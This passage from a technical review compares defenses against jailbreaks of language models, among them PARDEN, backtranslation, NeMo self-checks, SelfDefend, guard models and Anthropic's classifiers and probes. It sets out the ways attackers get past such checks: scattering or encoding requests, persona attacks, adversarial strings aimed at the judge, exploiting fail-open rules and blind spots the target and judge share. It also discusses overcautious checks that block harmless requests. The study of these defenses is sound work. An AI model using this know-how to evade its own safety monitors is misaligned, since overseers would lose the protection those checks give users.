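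Their method, PARDEN, uses that refusal as the verdict. After the target model writes a reply, code puts the reply in brackets in a new prompt that omits the original request, adds a few short harmless texts as examples, and asks the model to repeat the reply safely. The model should copy a harmless reply and refuse to repeat a harmful one, as it would refuse a plain harmful request.

To tell copying from refusing, the code measures how similar the two texts are. It uses BLEU, a score that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones:

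BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the repetition that also occur in the original, and wₙ is the weight given to sequences of that length. BP is a penalty for a repetition that is shorter than the original. A perfect copy has every pₙ equal to 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the score is 1. The score falls as the wording moves further from the original.

If y is the reply and t is a threshold chosen by the deployer, the verdict is:

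- harmful, if BLEU(y, REPEAT(y)) < t
- harmless, otherwise

Raising t catches more harmful replies but also flags more harmless ones. In the tests on Llama-2-7B, harmless replies scored 0.946 on average and harmful ones 0.435. A refusal can score well above zero because it may describe the text the model declines to repeat. For instance, the model's refusal to repeat a fake news story about a cyberattack scored 0.49.

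### How well repetition worked

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster compared PARDEN with the yes-or-no question from *LLM Self Defense*. They collected 552 harmless instructions and obtained several hundred harmful replies, partly by starting the model's reply for it with words of agreement. They tested two kinds of harmful text. "Behaviors" are mostly replies to harmful instructions, and "strings" are mostly insults and threats. These are five of their 15 comparisons:

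| Judge | Model that wrote the replies | Harmful text | Yes-or-no question: true positives, false positives | PARDEN: true positives, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | Behaviors | 90.0%, 24.8% | 90.0%, 2.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Behaviors | 90.0%, 66.7% | 90.0%, 7.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Claude 2.1 | Strings | 69.2%, 2.7% | 90.0%, 1.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | Llama-2-7B | Behaviors | 76.7%, 1.1% | 76.7%, 1.3% |
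| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | Behaviors | 90.0%, 94.8% | 90.0%, 100.0% |

When Llama-2 judged its own replies, PARDEN cut the false positive rate by more than 90% without catching fewer harmful replies. It also did better in nine of the ten comparisons in which the judge had substantial safety training. The exception was Claude 2.1 judging Llama-2's harmful behaviors, where the false positive rates were nearly equal.

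Claude's improvement from 69.2% to 90.0% applies only to insults and threats. The researchers could not get Claude 2.1 to produce enough harmful behaviors to test how well it judged them, so this figure is weak evidence of its ability to catch dangerous instructions.

PARDEN can only detect text that the judge would refuse to write, which is why it failed with Mistral-7B. That model had so little safety training that it would write harmful text on request, and it repeated harmful text just as readily. In four of the five tests with Mistral as the judge, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful replies also flagged every harmless one.

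The results are weaker evidence for the domain-shift argument than for the method, because PARDEN's prompt contained examples and the yes-or-no question had none. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a check scores a random harmful reply as more suspicious than a random harmless one, was 0.922 for the yes-or-no question. When the model repeated the full reply, PARDEN's AUC was 0.941 without examples and 0.955 with them. The examples may therefore account for a good part of the improvement, and adding examples to the yes-or-no question might have narrowed the gap.

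PARDEN is also consistent with the finding that models often label a request harmful and then answer it. In those experiments, the jailbreak was still in the prompt when the model answered. PARDEN removes the jailbreak and relies on the model's tendency to refuse, which safety training has made strong for plainly harmful text. Whether a label or a refusal works better as the verdict probably depends on the model.

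Repeating a long reply takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried stopping the repetition after a fixed number of tokens. The model still read the whole reply, but the code compared only the beginning with the model's copy. Stopping after 60 tokens gave an AUC of 0.960, slightly better than full repetition, because small copying errors accumulate in long harmless texts. With five tokens the AUC was still 0.944, but it fell to 0.757 without the examples.

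Zhang, Zhang and Foerster found that models also repeat gibberish badly, which suggests that the method could raise false alarms on harmless replies containing random passwords or encoded data.

### Guessing the request from the reply

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, also use the model's refusals, but they test whether it refuses a request rather than whether it refuses to repeat a reply. They observe that most safety-trained models refuse harmful requests that are worded plainly, so a defender who could recover the plain request behind a jailbreak could send it to the target model and check whether it refuses.

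Their procedure has five steps:

1. The target answers the user's request. If it refuses, the code returns a fixed refusal and stops.
2. A language model reads only the reply and guesses what the user asked. If several requests are possible, it must give the most harmful one.
3. The code tests whether the guess fits the reply. If it doesn't, the user gets the original reply.
4. The target answers the guessed request.
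5. If the target refuses the guess, the code refuses the original request. Otherwise, the user gets the original reply.

In one example, an attack disguised a request to steal from a charity as a role-play about a heist, and GPT-3.5 wrote the plan. The guessed request was "Steal from a high-value target". GPT-3.5 refused that request, so the defense blocked the plan.

The test in the third step measures how likely the target would have been to write the original reply in answer to the guess:

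ℓ = (1/N) Σ log p(rᵢ | G, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here G is the guessed request, rᵢ is the i-th token of the reply and N is the number of tokens tested (150). The researchers skipped the rest of the check if ℓ was below −2, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 14%. They could apply this filter only to the open models, because they had no access to GPT-3.5's probabilities.

Wang, Bai and colleagues compared backtranslation with a more direct output check, in which the target model rates the harmfulness of its own reply from 1 to 10. They used 50 harmful requests and several kinds of attack. A grading model decided whether each attack had succeeded. Except in the persuasion test, an attack counted as a success only if the grading model rated the reply 10 out of 10 for harm.

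| Target model | Kind of attack | ASR without defense | ASR with rating check | ASR with backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | Strings found by computer search | 92% | 70% | 2% |
| Vicuna-13B | Fluent prompts evolved by a program | 96% | 88% | 4% |
| Vicuna-13B | Rewriting by another language model | 92% | 68% | 6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Rewriting by another language model | 36% | 18% | 2% |
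| GPT-3.5 | Rewriting by another language model | 64% | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | Persuasive wording | 92% | 70% | 30% |

Backtranslation did much better than the rating check in each of these tests, but the rating check matched or slightly beat it in a few others on Llama-2. The persuasion results used a different scale and counted any reply above the lowest harm rating as a success, so that row is not directly comparable with the others. When the rewriting attack could query the defended system and adjust to it, its ASR against Vicuna rose from 6% to 44%.

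The rating check was a fairly weak baseline. Llama-2 and Vicuna rated most harmless material as unethical or illegal, so the researchers blocked only replies that these models rated 10, the maximum. For GPT-3.5, they blocked anything rated 5 or more. A simpler question or a better threshold might have helped. Although Vicuna could not rate harm sensibly, it was quite capable of refusing a plainly worded request.

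Most of backtranslation's remaining problems come from guessing the request. Telling the model to guess the most harmful possibility makes the check sensitive, but it can also make a legitimate reply look like the answer to a suspicious request. For example, if a chapter of a novel includes a phishing email, the model might guess that the user wanted a phishing email. The filter helps only when the guess fits the reply poorly. On 80 harmless prompts, Vicuna's average quality rating fell from 6.80 to 6.11 without the filter and to 6.34 with it. The ratings for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 fell by about 0.1.

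The filter also introduces a weakness because it sends the user the original reply whenever the guess seems wrong. If an attacker gets the target to answer in cipher, a poor guess could let the harmful reply through. Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not handle ciphers.

The refusal check could also mistake helpful replies for refusals. The code searches the whole reply for phrases on a list that includes "illegal", "not appropriate" and "Hello!". A helpful answer about which fireworks are illegal would count as a refusal at the first step, and the user would get the stock apology instead.

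The full procedure roughly doubled the average time for harmless prompts on Vicuna, from 42 to 87 seconds on the researchers' hardware. Most refusals are apparent from the first few words, so the researchers also tried generating only 20 tokens in the fourth step. That reduced the time to 50 seconds and raised the attack success rate of the searched strings only from 2% to 4%.

Backtranslation is only partly a self-check. The decision always depended on whether the target itself refused, but in the main experiments Vicuna guessed the requests for all three targets, so a different model handled that step for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. When Vicuna was the target, the choice of guesser made little difference, with ASRs between 2% and 8% for three different guessers.

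### Self-checks in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails offers self-checks as ready-made components called rails. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, as of October 2026, a deployer turns one on by naming it in a configuration file and writing its question in a second file. The software will not start if a check has no question. For each message, it inserts the user's text or the bot's reply into the question and asks the model for a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the code blocks the message by sending "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" and ending processing.

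NVIDIA supplies two sample questions for each check and advises deployers to treat them only as starting points. For input, the simple question is whether the message would make a model break moderation policies, which are left undefined. The complex one lists conditions for blocking a message, such as abusive language, garbled text, requests to impersonate someone, and code. Those rules may suit a company's human-resources bot, but blocking code would make a programming assistant useless.

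*Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* shows how much the results of such a check can vary, based on tests NVIDIA ran between June 2023 and March 2024. With the simple question, four models blocked between 63% and 80% of 100 harmful prompts and allowed 97% to 100% of 100 helpful ones. The model at 63%, Gemini 1.0 Pro, returned errors on another 36% of the harmful prompts, which may have come from its provider's own filter.

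NVIDIA tested the complex question on ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 user messages of which about 7% are harmful, and compared it with the guard model Llama Guard. GPT-3.5 with the complex question caught 85% of the harmful messages, while Llama Guard caught 44%. But only 16% of the messages the self-check flagged were harmful, compared with 67% for Llama Guard. These figures imply that the self-check wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless messages and Llama Guard about 2%. NVIDIA describes the self-check as overly defensive.

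The model may have raised some of these false alarms because it followed instructions. The complex question includes instructions to block code and impersonation, whereas the ToxicChat labels concern harm. Blocking a harmless message with a few lines of code would therefore count as an error even though the model had applied the rule correctly. The comparison reflects the wording of the question as well as the model's judgment.

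In NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, an automated scanner attacked a sample bot that already had instructions and rules about its topics. Adding input and output self-checks raised protection or left it unchanged in 11 of 12 categories of attack. Protection against requests to write malware rose from 93.7% to 100%. It fell only against "dan" attacks, which give the model an unrestricted persona, from 61.3% to 52.7%.

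A check that can only block messages should not make a bot easier to attack, so this drop may come from variation between runs or from how the scanner detects refusals. The experiment did not measure how often the bot blocked legitimate users.

### When the model returns no verdict

A self-check that uses a reasoning model can run out of tokens before it answers yes or no, because the model's reasoning counts toward the deployer's token limit. NVIDIA's standard code treats an empty answer as unsafe and blocks the message. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, and NVIDIA advises deployers to set a limit large enough for both the reasoning and the verdict.

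Engineers call this failing closed. It is safer against attackers, who could otherwise get past the check by making the judge reason for too long. But it also means refusing ordinary users whose requests take too much reasoning to assess, even though the model never judged those requests harmful. The software logs a warning, so a deployer who reads the logs can distinguish these refusals from real verdicts and raise the limit.

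Backtranslation's filter instead fails open, letting the reply through when its guess at the request is poor. Either rule can affect protection as much as the wording of the question does, particularly if an attacker can trigger it on purpose.

### When a self-check uses another model

By default, a NeMo self-check uses the same model that answers the user, which fits the definition of a self-check. But the deployer can configure a different model. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe an update that allows several self-checks on the same message, each with its own question and model. The checks run in order until one blocks the message. In NVIDIA's example, GPT-5.5 answers the user and GPT-4.1 mini runs two output checks, one for inappropriate content and one for leaked data.

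Both arrangements use the same question, code and name, "self-check", but different model weights. The second is screening by a separate model, even though that model has not been trained as a guard. If a deployer names no model for a particular check, the software uses the general model for self-checks or, if there is none, the main model. Two companies can therefore both report using NeMo's self-check while relying on quite different models to judge.

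A judge smaller than the main model is cheaper and faster, and a jailbreak written for the main model may not work on it. It may also recognize less, as GPT-4.1 mini did in the study of risks to older adults. Results for a model that judges its own text are weak evidence of how such a pairing will perform, so a deployer would need to test the exact combination of answering model, judge and question.

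## Screening by a separate model running alongside

A self-check usually makes the user wait, because the extra call runs before the target model starts or after it finishes. SelfDefend, which Wang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, runs the check while the target is writing. Its screener can be a copy of the target or a different model, and comparing the two helps show how much the choice of screening model matters.

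### How SelfDefend works

The design borrows from a protection against memory attacks. When a program calls a function, it uses a part of memory called the stack to store the address it should return to. An attacker who overflows that memory can overwrite the address and take control of the program. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of the address out of the attacker's reach, so the computer can detect the change.

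SelfDefend's shadow model has no copy of the answer to compare. The resemblance is that it runs beside the target and controls whether the answer gets out:

1. Code sends the request to the target and the shadow model at the same time. The shadow model receives it inside a checking question.
2. The target writes its answer as usual, but the code holds the answer back.
3. If the shadow model outputs "No", meaning that it found nothing harmful, the code releases the answer.
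4. If the shadow model names a harmful part instead, the code sends a refusal that quotes this part and states that it violated the safety policy.

The quoted part gives a legitimate user a reason for the refusal. It could also help an attacker work out what to reword.

The direct question, which asks the shadow model to copy out any harmful part of the request, goes back to an earlier proposal by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, argued that every jailbreak must contain a harmful request, so a second model could find it. They tested this by hand, with one example of each of three kinds of attack. But some attacks split the request into fragments or only hint at it, which leaves no harmful passage to copy. For these, the full system adds the intent question, which works from a summary of the request and comes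 with two worked examples.

### Results when a model screens for itself

Wang and colleagues first used the January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as both target and shadow model. Over ten kinds of attack, GPT-3.5 had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 65.5% without a defense. SelfDefend lowered it to 59.8% with the direct question and 23.6% with the intent question. GPT-4's ASR fell from 31.5% to 5.0% with the direct question and 9.4% with the intent question. GPT-4 could find the harmful part without the extra step of writing a summary, which GPT-3.5 needed.

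The results behind these averages vary widely by attack. Against an attack that breaks a request into pieces and replaces its key words, GPT-3.5's ASR fell only from 78% to 71% with its better question, while GPT-4's fell from 74% to 4%. Both models are old, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models would do in either role.

With the better question for each model, the share of the 805 ordinary prompts that got an answer fell from 97.7% to 97.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 97.3% to 94.6% for GPT-4.

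### What running in parallel saves

Wang and colleagues define the extra delay as the total time with SelfDefend minus the time the target needs alone. If the answer takes a seconds and the check takes c seconds, running them one after the other takes a + c. Running them together takes whichever is longer, so ideally:

extra delay = max(0, c − a)

For a harmless request, the check often only has to output the word "No". In three of the four combinations of model and question, more than 95% of the ordinary prompts had no extra delay. For GPT-3.5 with the intent question, the figure was about 80%, probably because the model has to write its summary first.

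Jailbreak prompts took longer to check. Checking them added an average of 0.06 seconds to the user's wait when GPT-3.5 was both the target and the checker, and 0.35 seconds when GPT-4 was both. GPT-4 refuses many of these prompts in one sentence, so the target can finish its response before the check is done.

A delay of zero means only that the complete answer arrives no later than it would without SelfDefend. Chatbots usually show an answer as the model writes it, but SelfDefend can't show the first word until the verdict arrives. SelfDefend also wastes computation on blocked requests, because the target has already started answering them. An input check that runs first avoids this waste but is slower for ordinary users.

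### The same system with a different judge

Because GPT-4 was expensive and other companies might not want to send it their users' requests, Wang and colleagues trained two smaller screeners, one for each checking question. They had GPT-4 answer both questions for 38,961 prompts from a public Anthropic collection of people's attempts to attack AI assistants. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 80% of the results and kept the rest for validation.

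The four questions about the judge show how little changes when one of these screeners replaces the copy of GPT-4:

| Question | GPT-4 guards GPT-4 | Tuned Llama-2-7B guards GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights judge? | The target's | Another model's |
| Same response or separate call? | Separate call, in parallel | Separate call, in parallel |
| What text does the judge read? | Request | Request |
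| What enforces the verdict? | Code outside the model | Code outside the model |

When GPT-4 screens requests to GPT-4, the defense is a self-check. The tuned model is a separate screener, but it isn't fully independent of the target because it learned to imitate GPT-4's verdicts and may have copied its mistakes.

The next table gives average results over the ten attacks. An attack counts as a success in the ASR only if it got past both the screener and the target's own refusals.

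| Target | Screener | Question | Average ASR | Ordinary prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Direct | 59.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Intent | 23.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Tuned Llama-2-7B | Direct | 15.4% | 94.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Tuned Llama-2-7B | Intent | 12.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Direct | 5.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Intent | 9.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | Tuned Llama-2-7B | Direct | 11.3% | 94.7% |
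| GPT-4 | Tuned Llama-2-7B | Intent | 8.9% | 97.0% |

In this test, the quality of the judge mattered more than its separation from the target. Moving the judgment to another model helped GPT-3.5 a great deal but did not help GPT-4, which did best when it checked itself. The screener had been tuned to imitate GPT-4, a much better judge than GPT-3.5, but it did not judge as well as GPT-4 did.

Because the screener was small and trained only on English data, it also missed many harmful requests in Bengali. With the direct question, it judged 72% of them safe, compared with 14% for GPT-4. But it was fast, adding no more than about 0.01 seconds on average to ordinary prompts. Its longest average delay for any kind of attack was 0.39 seconds, compared with 1.56 seconds for GPT-4.

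Each screener also missed some attacks that the other caught. The intent screener correctly summarized a disguised request for a neutral article on the pros and cons of funding a gambling addiction with payday loans, but judged it harmless. The direct screener caught it. When another attack scattered its request in fragments, the direct screener found nothing, but the intent screener identified the goal. Running both screeners together with GPT-4 as the target lowered the average attack success rate to 5.8%, but GPT-4 then answered only 94.5% of the ordinary prompts.

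Wang and colleagues report that their tuned system beat seven other defenses in 55 of 60 combinations of attack and target. The comparison favors SelfDefend because its figures include the target's own refusals, while those for guard models such as Llama Guard measure only the guard. SelfDefend still led, but by much less, when the researchers compared the screeners alone over four targets. The average ASR was 22.0% for the direct screener, 18.4% for the intent screener and 26.3% for Llama Guard 3.

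The SelfDefend paper also argues for preferring its architecture to a guard model. But a deployer can run a guard model in parallel too. Another of the paper's tests placed Llama Guard 3 beside GPT-4 and let three automated attacks query the whole system. The attacks succeeded 7% to 24% of the time, compared with 6% to 24% for the tuned screeners. SelfDefend is fast because its screener runs at the same time as the main model, and any fast judge can run that way.

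### Models trained to be guards

Companies now offer models trained specifically for screening. OpenAI made one of them, gpt-oss-safeguard, from its general-purpose gpt-oss models, so comparing the two helps show what this training adds. The safeguard model comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. The deployer supplies a written policy with each text, and the model reasons about whether the text violates the policy.

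OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the guards with general models given the same policies. One measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) with the true positive rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | Correct on every policy supplied | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
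|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

In the first column's test, the model gets several policies at once, and one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. Guard training improved the larger model by almost 14 points on this test, but by only about 2.5 points on the two simpler ones. On ToxicChat, the general model gpt-5-thinking still did slightly better than both guards. A strong general model may therefore apply a simple rule nearly as well as a trained guard, though it will usually cost more to run.

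OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every text is slow and expensive. In its own products, it uses smaller classifiers to choose which content to send to Safety Reasoner, a similar internal model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading approach when a deployer lacks training examples, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when good explanations matter more than speed.

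Meta's Llama Guard 4 uses a fixed list of hazards instead, including violent crime, weapons and privacy. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any hazard categories that apply. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, which sends each token through a shared component and one of several specialized ones. Meta removed the specialized components, which left 12 billion weights, and trained the remaining model to classify text and images. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 is meant for the Llama 4 models and uses the same image encoder and the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

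When Llama Guard 4 screens requests for Llama 4 Scout, the judge's weights differ from the target's, but much of what the judge learned before guard training came from the same source. Deployers who want a judge with different blind spots therefore have reason to check what a guard was built from.

In Meta's tests on English replies, which NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. These figures are averages over 13 categories, including defamation and elections, where a judge may need current facts, so they don't measure how well the model stops jailbreaks for dangerous instructions. In some internal tests, Meta also found that screening requests prevented more violations than screening replies but caused more refusals. Screening replies gives the target model a chance to answer a risky request safely.

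### One guard as an input and output filter

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested that choice with a newer kind of judge. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, answers a question set by the developer with a probability and no explanation. They used it to protect Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with little resistance to harmful requests. They sent 720 harmful requests that used no jailbreaks, along with the 250 safe questions in XSTest.

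As an input filter, Jev blocked any request it rated at least 50% likely to be harmful. In a tiered version, it blocked requests rated 90% or higher and let through those below 30%. For the requests in between, the target model wrote a reply, and Jev judged only the reply.

| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
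| Input filter with some replies checked | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The compromise that checking replies seems to offer comes mostly from the choice of thresholds. When the researchers raised the input filter's threshold until it also refused 4.0% of the safe questions, the target answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts, fewer than with the tiered version. After they retuned the tiered version, the target answered 3.9%. That small advantage disappeared when they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. Both versions then answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the safe ones, and the best tiered setting checked no replies.

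The input filter blocked the legitimate question "What is suicide?", while the tiered version, which used the output check, let the target answer it. But six of the 13 replies the output check blocked were harmless, including one about choking an opponent in judo.

The researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer. When one of them read 40 of the target's answers to harmful prompts, 34 contained harmful content, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. The filter would also make much less difference for a target that already refused most plain requests. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and Zhang, 2026) separately compared judges under attack and found that they had different weaknesses. Jev was the fastest, but it flagged 27% of harmless requests, more than any other judge.

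### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's guards cover a narrower field, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a constitution, a written list of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is not, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and replies of both kinds. The researchers then varied these by translating, rewording and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and trained the guards on the results.

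One classifier read the request and another read the reply. After each token of the reply, the output classifier estimated whether the complete text would be harmful, and code stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore see the answer as the target wrote it, whereas SelfDefend withholds the answer until its verdict arrives. But some harmful text may reach the user before the classifier detects it.

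In an early test, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten dangerous questions, and offered up to $15,000. The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one. Enforcement by code outside the model is reliable only if that code is correct. One report looked like a success only because a bug let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the text.

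That early version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later one refused more than 95% of new jailbreaks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then found two weaknesses in judging requests and replies separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the target model reply in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the request. These disguises also made the target less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises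 that reduce capability less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the reply as the target model writes it. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier in front, which passed only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. Because a false alarm by the smaller classifier led to a second check instead of a refusal, that classifier could use little compute and be overcautious.

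### Reading the target's activations

The latest version of Anthropic's system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the target's own hidden states, also called activations. This is an intermediate case between a self-check and a separate guard. The target's weights produce the representation, but a rule that the researchers trained separately turns it into a verdict. At each token t, the probe computes:

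pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ contains the target's activations from all its layers, W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and σ is the logistic function. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens before applying σ, so that one odd token would not trigger an alarm.

They also had to deal with a problem in the labels. Each label applied to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would have taught the probe to suspect the harmless beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's error by:

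wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum runs over the tokens s in the exchange, z̄ is the averaged score, and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. The tokens that the probe scores as most harmful get the most weight. The probe therefore needs to give a harmful exchange a high score only where the harm appears, and it is heavily penalized for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

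The probe costs almost nothing because the target has already computed the activations. In the researchers' example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

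z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. People paid to attack each version of the system looked for high-risk attacks, meaning ones that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
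|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear. The ranking by robustness is less certain, because attackers succeeded once against the last system and twice against the exchange classifier, a difference of only one, and the protected models differed. Expert attackers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

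The probe's errors resembled the external classifier's less than two external classifiers' errors resembled each other. This explains why combining the probe with the external classifier worked well, and it suggests that a judge built on the target's own representation is not necessarily redundant. But the comparison was only between detectors, so it did not measure whether the probe misses the same requests that the target wrongly answers, as one of Karne's monitors often did. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers.

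Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, detect harmful requests from the target model's activations before it writes anything. Their detector, HERALD, measures how strongly the activation at the request's last token points in a "harmful" direction at each layer, then classifies the request by how that measurement changes across layers. It tends to rise steadily for harmful requests and stay flat or fluctuate for harmless ones. On the best of four targets, HERALD had an average F1 of 89.3, compared with 87.8 for the strongest guard model. On the other three, it scored between 84.7 and 86.3. The researchers don't name the guard models, so it is hard to know how strong they were.

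This kind of detector avoids one weakness of self-checks, because it does not need the target model to output a judgment that a request is harmful. But the deployer needs access to the target model's internals and has to train a new detector for each new model.

### What changes when the judgment leaves the target

The largest practical difference between a separate screening model and a self-check is that the separate model can be trained on its own. Anthropic's researchers first tried classifiers that relied only on a prompt, then chose fine-tuning because it let them correct particular weaknesses and use less computation. A deployer who finds a weakness in a self-check can reword the question, but any further fix requires retraining the model that also answers every user.

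Developers can also update a separate guard without changing the target model. Anthropic, for example, can revise the constitution and generate new training data for the guard. A guard that takes its policy as input at run time may not even need retraining. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that Safety Reasoner lets OpenAI update policies in its products faster than it could retrain a classifier. Developers can also change the policy in a prompted self-check without retraining. The self-check improves automatically if a better model replaces the target, whereas an old guard may be unable to decode a code that the new target can.

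A separate guard takes less compute than a self-check when the target model is large. Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 with classifiers made from the much smaller Haiku models, while a self-check would have needed a second call to Opus. When the target is small, a self-check can take less compute. For example, Llama Guard 4 has eight times as many weights as the Qwen model in the Jev study.

However, isolation from the conversation comes from using a separate call, not separate weights. A self-check that reads only the reply is as isolated from the user's text as a separate guard model that reads only the reply. More isolation is not always better. Anthropic's output classifier missed coded replies because it had not read the request.

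A separate guard model still reads text that an attacker can influence. Wang and colleagues ran a computer search for strings that would make a judge pass harmful requests as safe. The search succeeded 100% of the time against the original Llama Guard and 99% of the time against the yes-or-no question from *LLM Self Defense*, but only 8% and 9% of the time against their own tuned screeners. Llama Guard's separate weights and training for the task did not protect it from an attack aimed directly at it.

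## Can a model be trusted to check itself?

An attack aimed directly at a judge can mislead a separate guard as well as a self-check, so the case against self-checks needs a more specific objection. The usual argument has three premises:

1. The judge has the same weights as the target, so it misses the requests that the target wrongly answers.
2. The judge reads text that the attacker wrote or influenced, so one attack can mislead both.
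3. A model is lenient toward its own work.

If these three premises are true, a self-check stops fewer attacks than its accuracy on a test set suggests. The premises are about how models behave, so experiments can test them, and each may hold for one design and fail for another. Altering the model's weights creates a further problem, because it changes both the target and the judge.

### Do the target and the judge miss the same attacks?

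An attack gets past a self-check only if the target answers it and the judge passes it as safe:

P(both fail) = P(target fails) × P(judge fails | target failed)

The last term is the judge's miss rate on the attacks that the target answered. If the two calls made independent errors, this rate would equal the judge's miss rate on all attacks, and a deployer could predict the share of attacks that would get through by multiplying two known figures. It would be higher if both calls tended to fail on the same attacks.

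The SelfDefend experiments allow this calculation, because Wang and colleagues report how often attacks got past GPT-4 as the target, as the judge and as both together. These are the results with the direct question:

| Kind of attack | Target fails | Judge fails | Both fail, if errors are independent | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request broken into pieces (DrAttack) | 74% | 5% | 3.7% | 4% |
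| Request only hinted at (Puzzler) | 90% | 27% | 24.3% | 26% |
| Rewriting by another language model (PAIR) | 33% | 11% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Rewriting with a wider search (TAP) | 31% | 10% | 3.1% | 8% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 7.6% | 14.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The judge missed at most 1% of the prompts in the other five attacks, which leaves too few failures to compare.

For both rewriting attacks, the prompts the model answered clearly overlap with those it missed as the judge. Wang and colleagues used 100 prompts for each attack, so the percentages are also counts. GPT-4 answered 33 of the PAIR prompts. As the judge, it passed 11 of the 100 as safe, 10 from the 33 it answered (30%) and 1 from the 67 it refused. If the 11 misses had been spread at random over the 100 prompts, an overlap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

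The judge thus caught 89% of these attacks overall, but only 70% of those the target answered. This still cut the ASR from 33% to 10%. A less accurate judge could have cut it further if its errors overlapped less with the target's. For example, a judge that missed 20% of the prompts, whether or not the target answered them, would have lowered the ASR to 6.6%.

DrAttack is only weak evidence against shared blind spots. The observed joint rate of 4% is very close to the 3.7% expected from independent errors, but it could hardly have been much different. GPT-4 answered 74 of the 100 prompts, so even if all five of the judge's misses had been among them, the joint rate would have been only 5%. Puzzler has the same problem, with a maximum of 27%. The comparison can reveal shared blind spots only if the target refuses a good share of the attacks.

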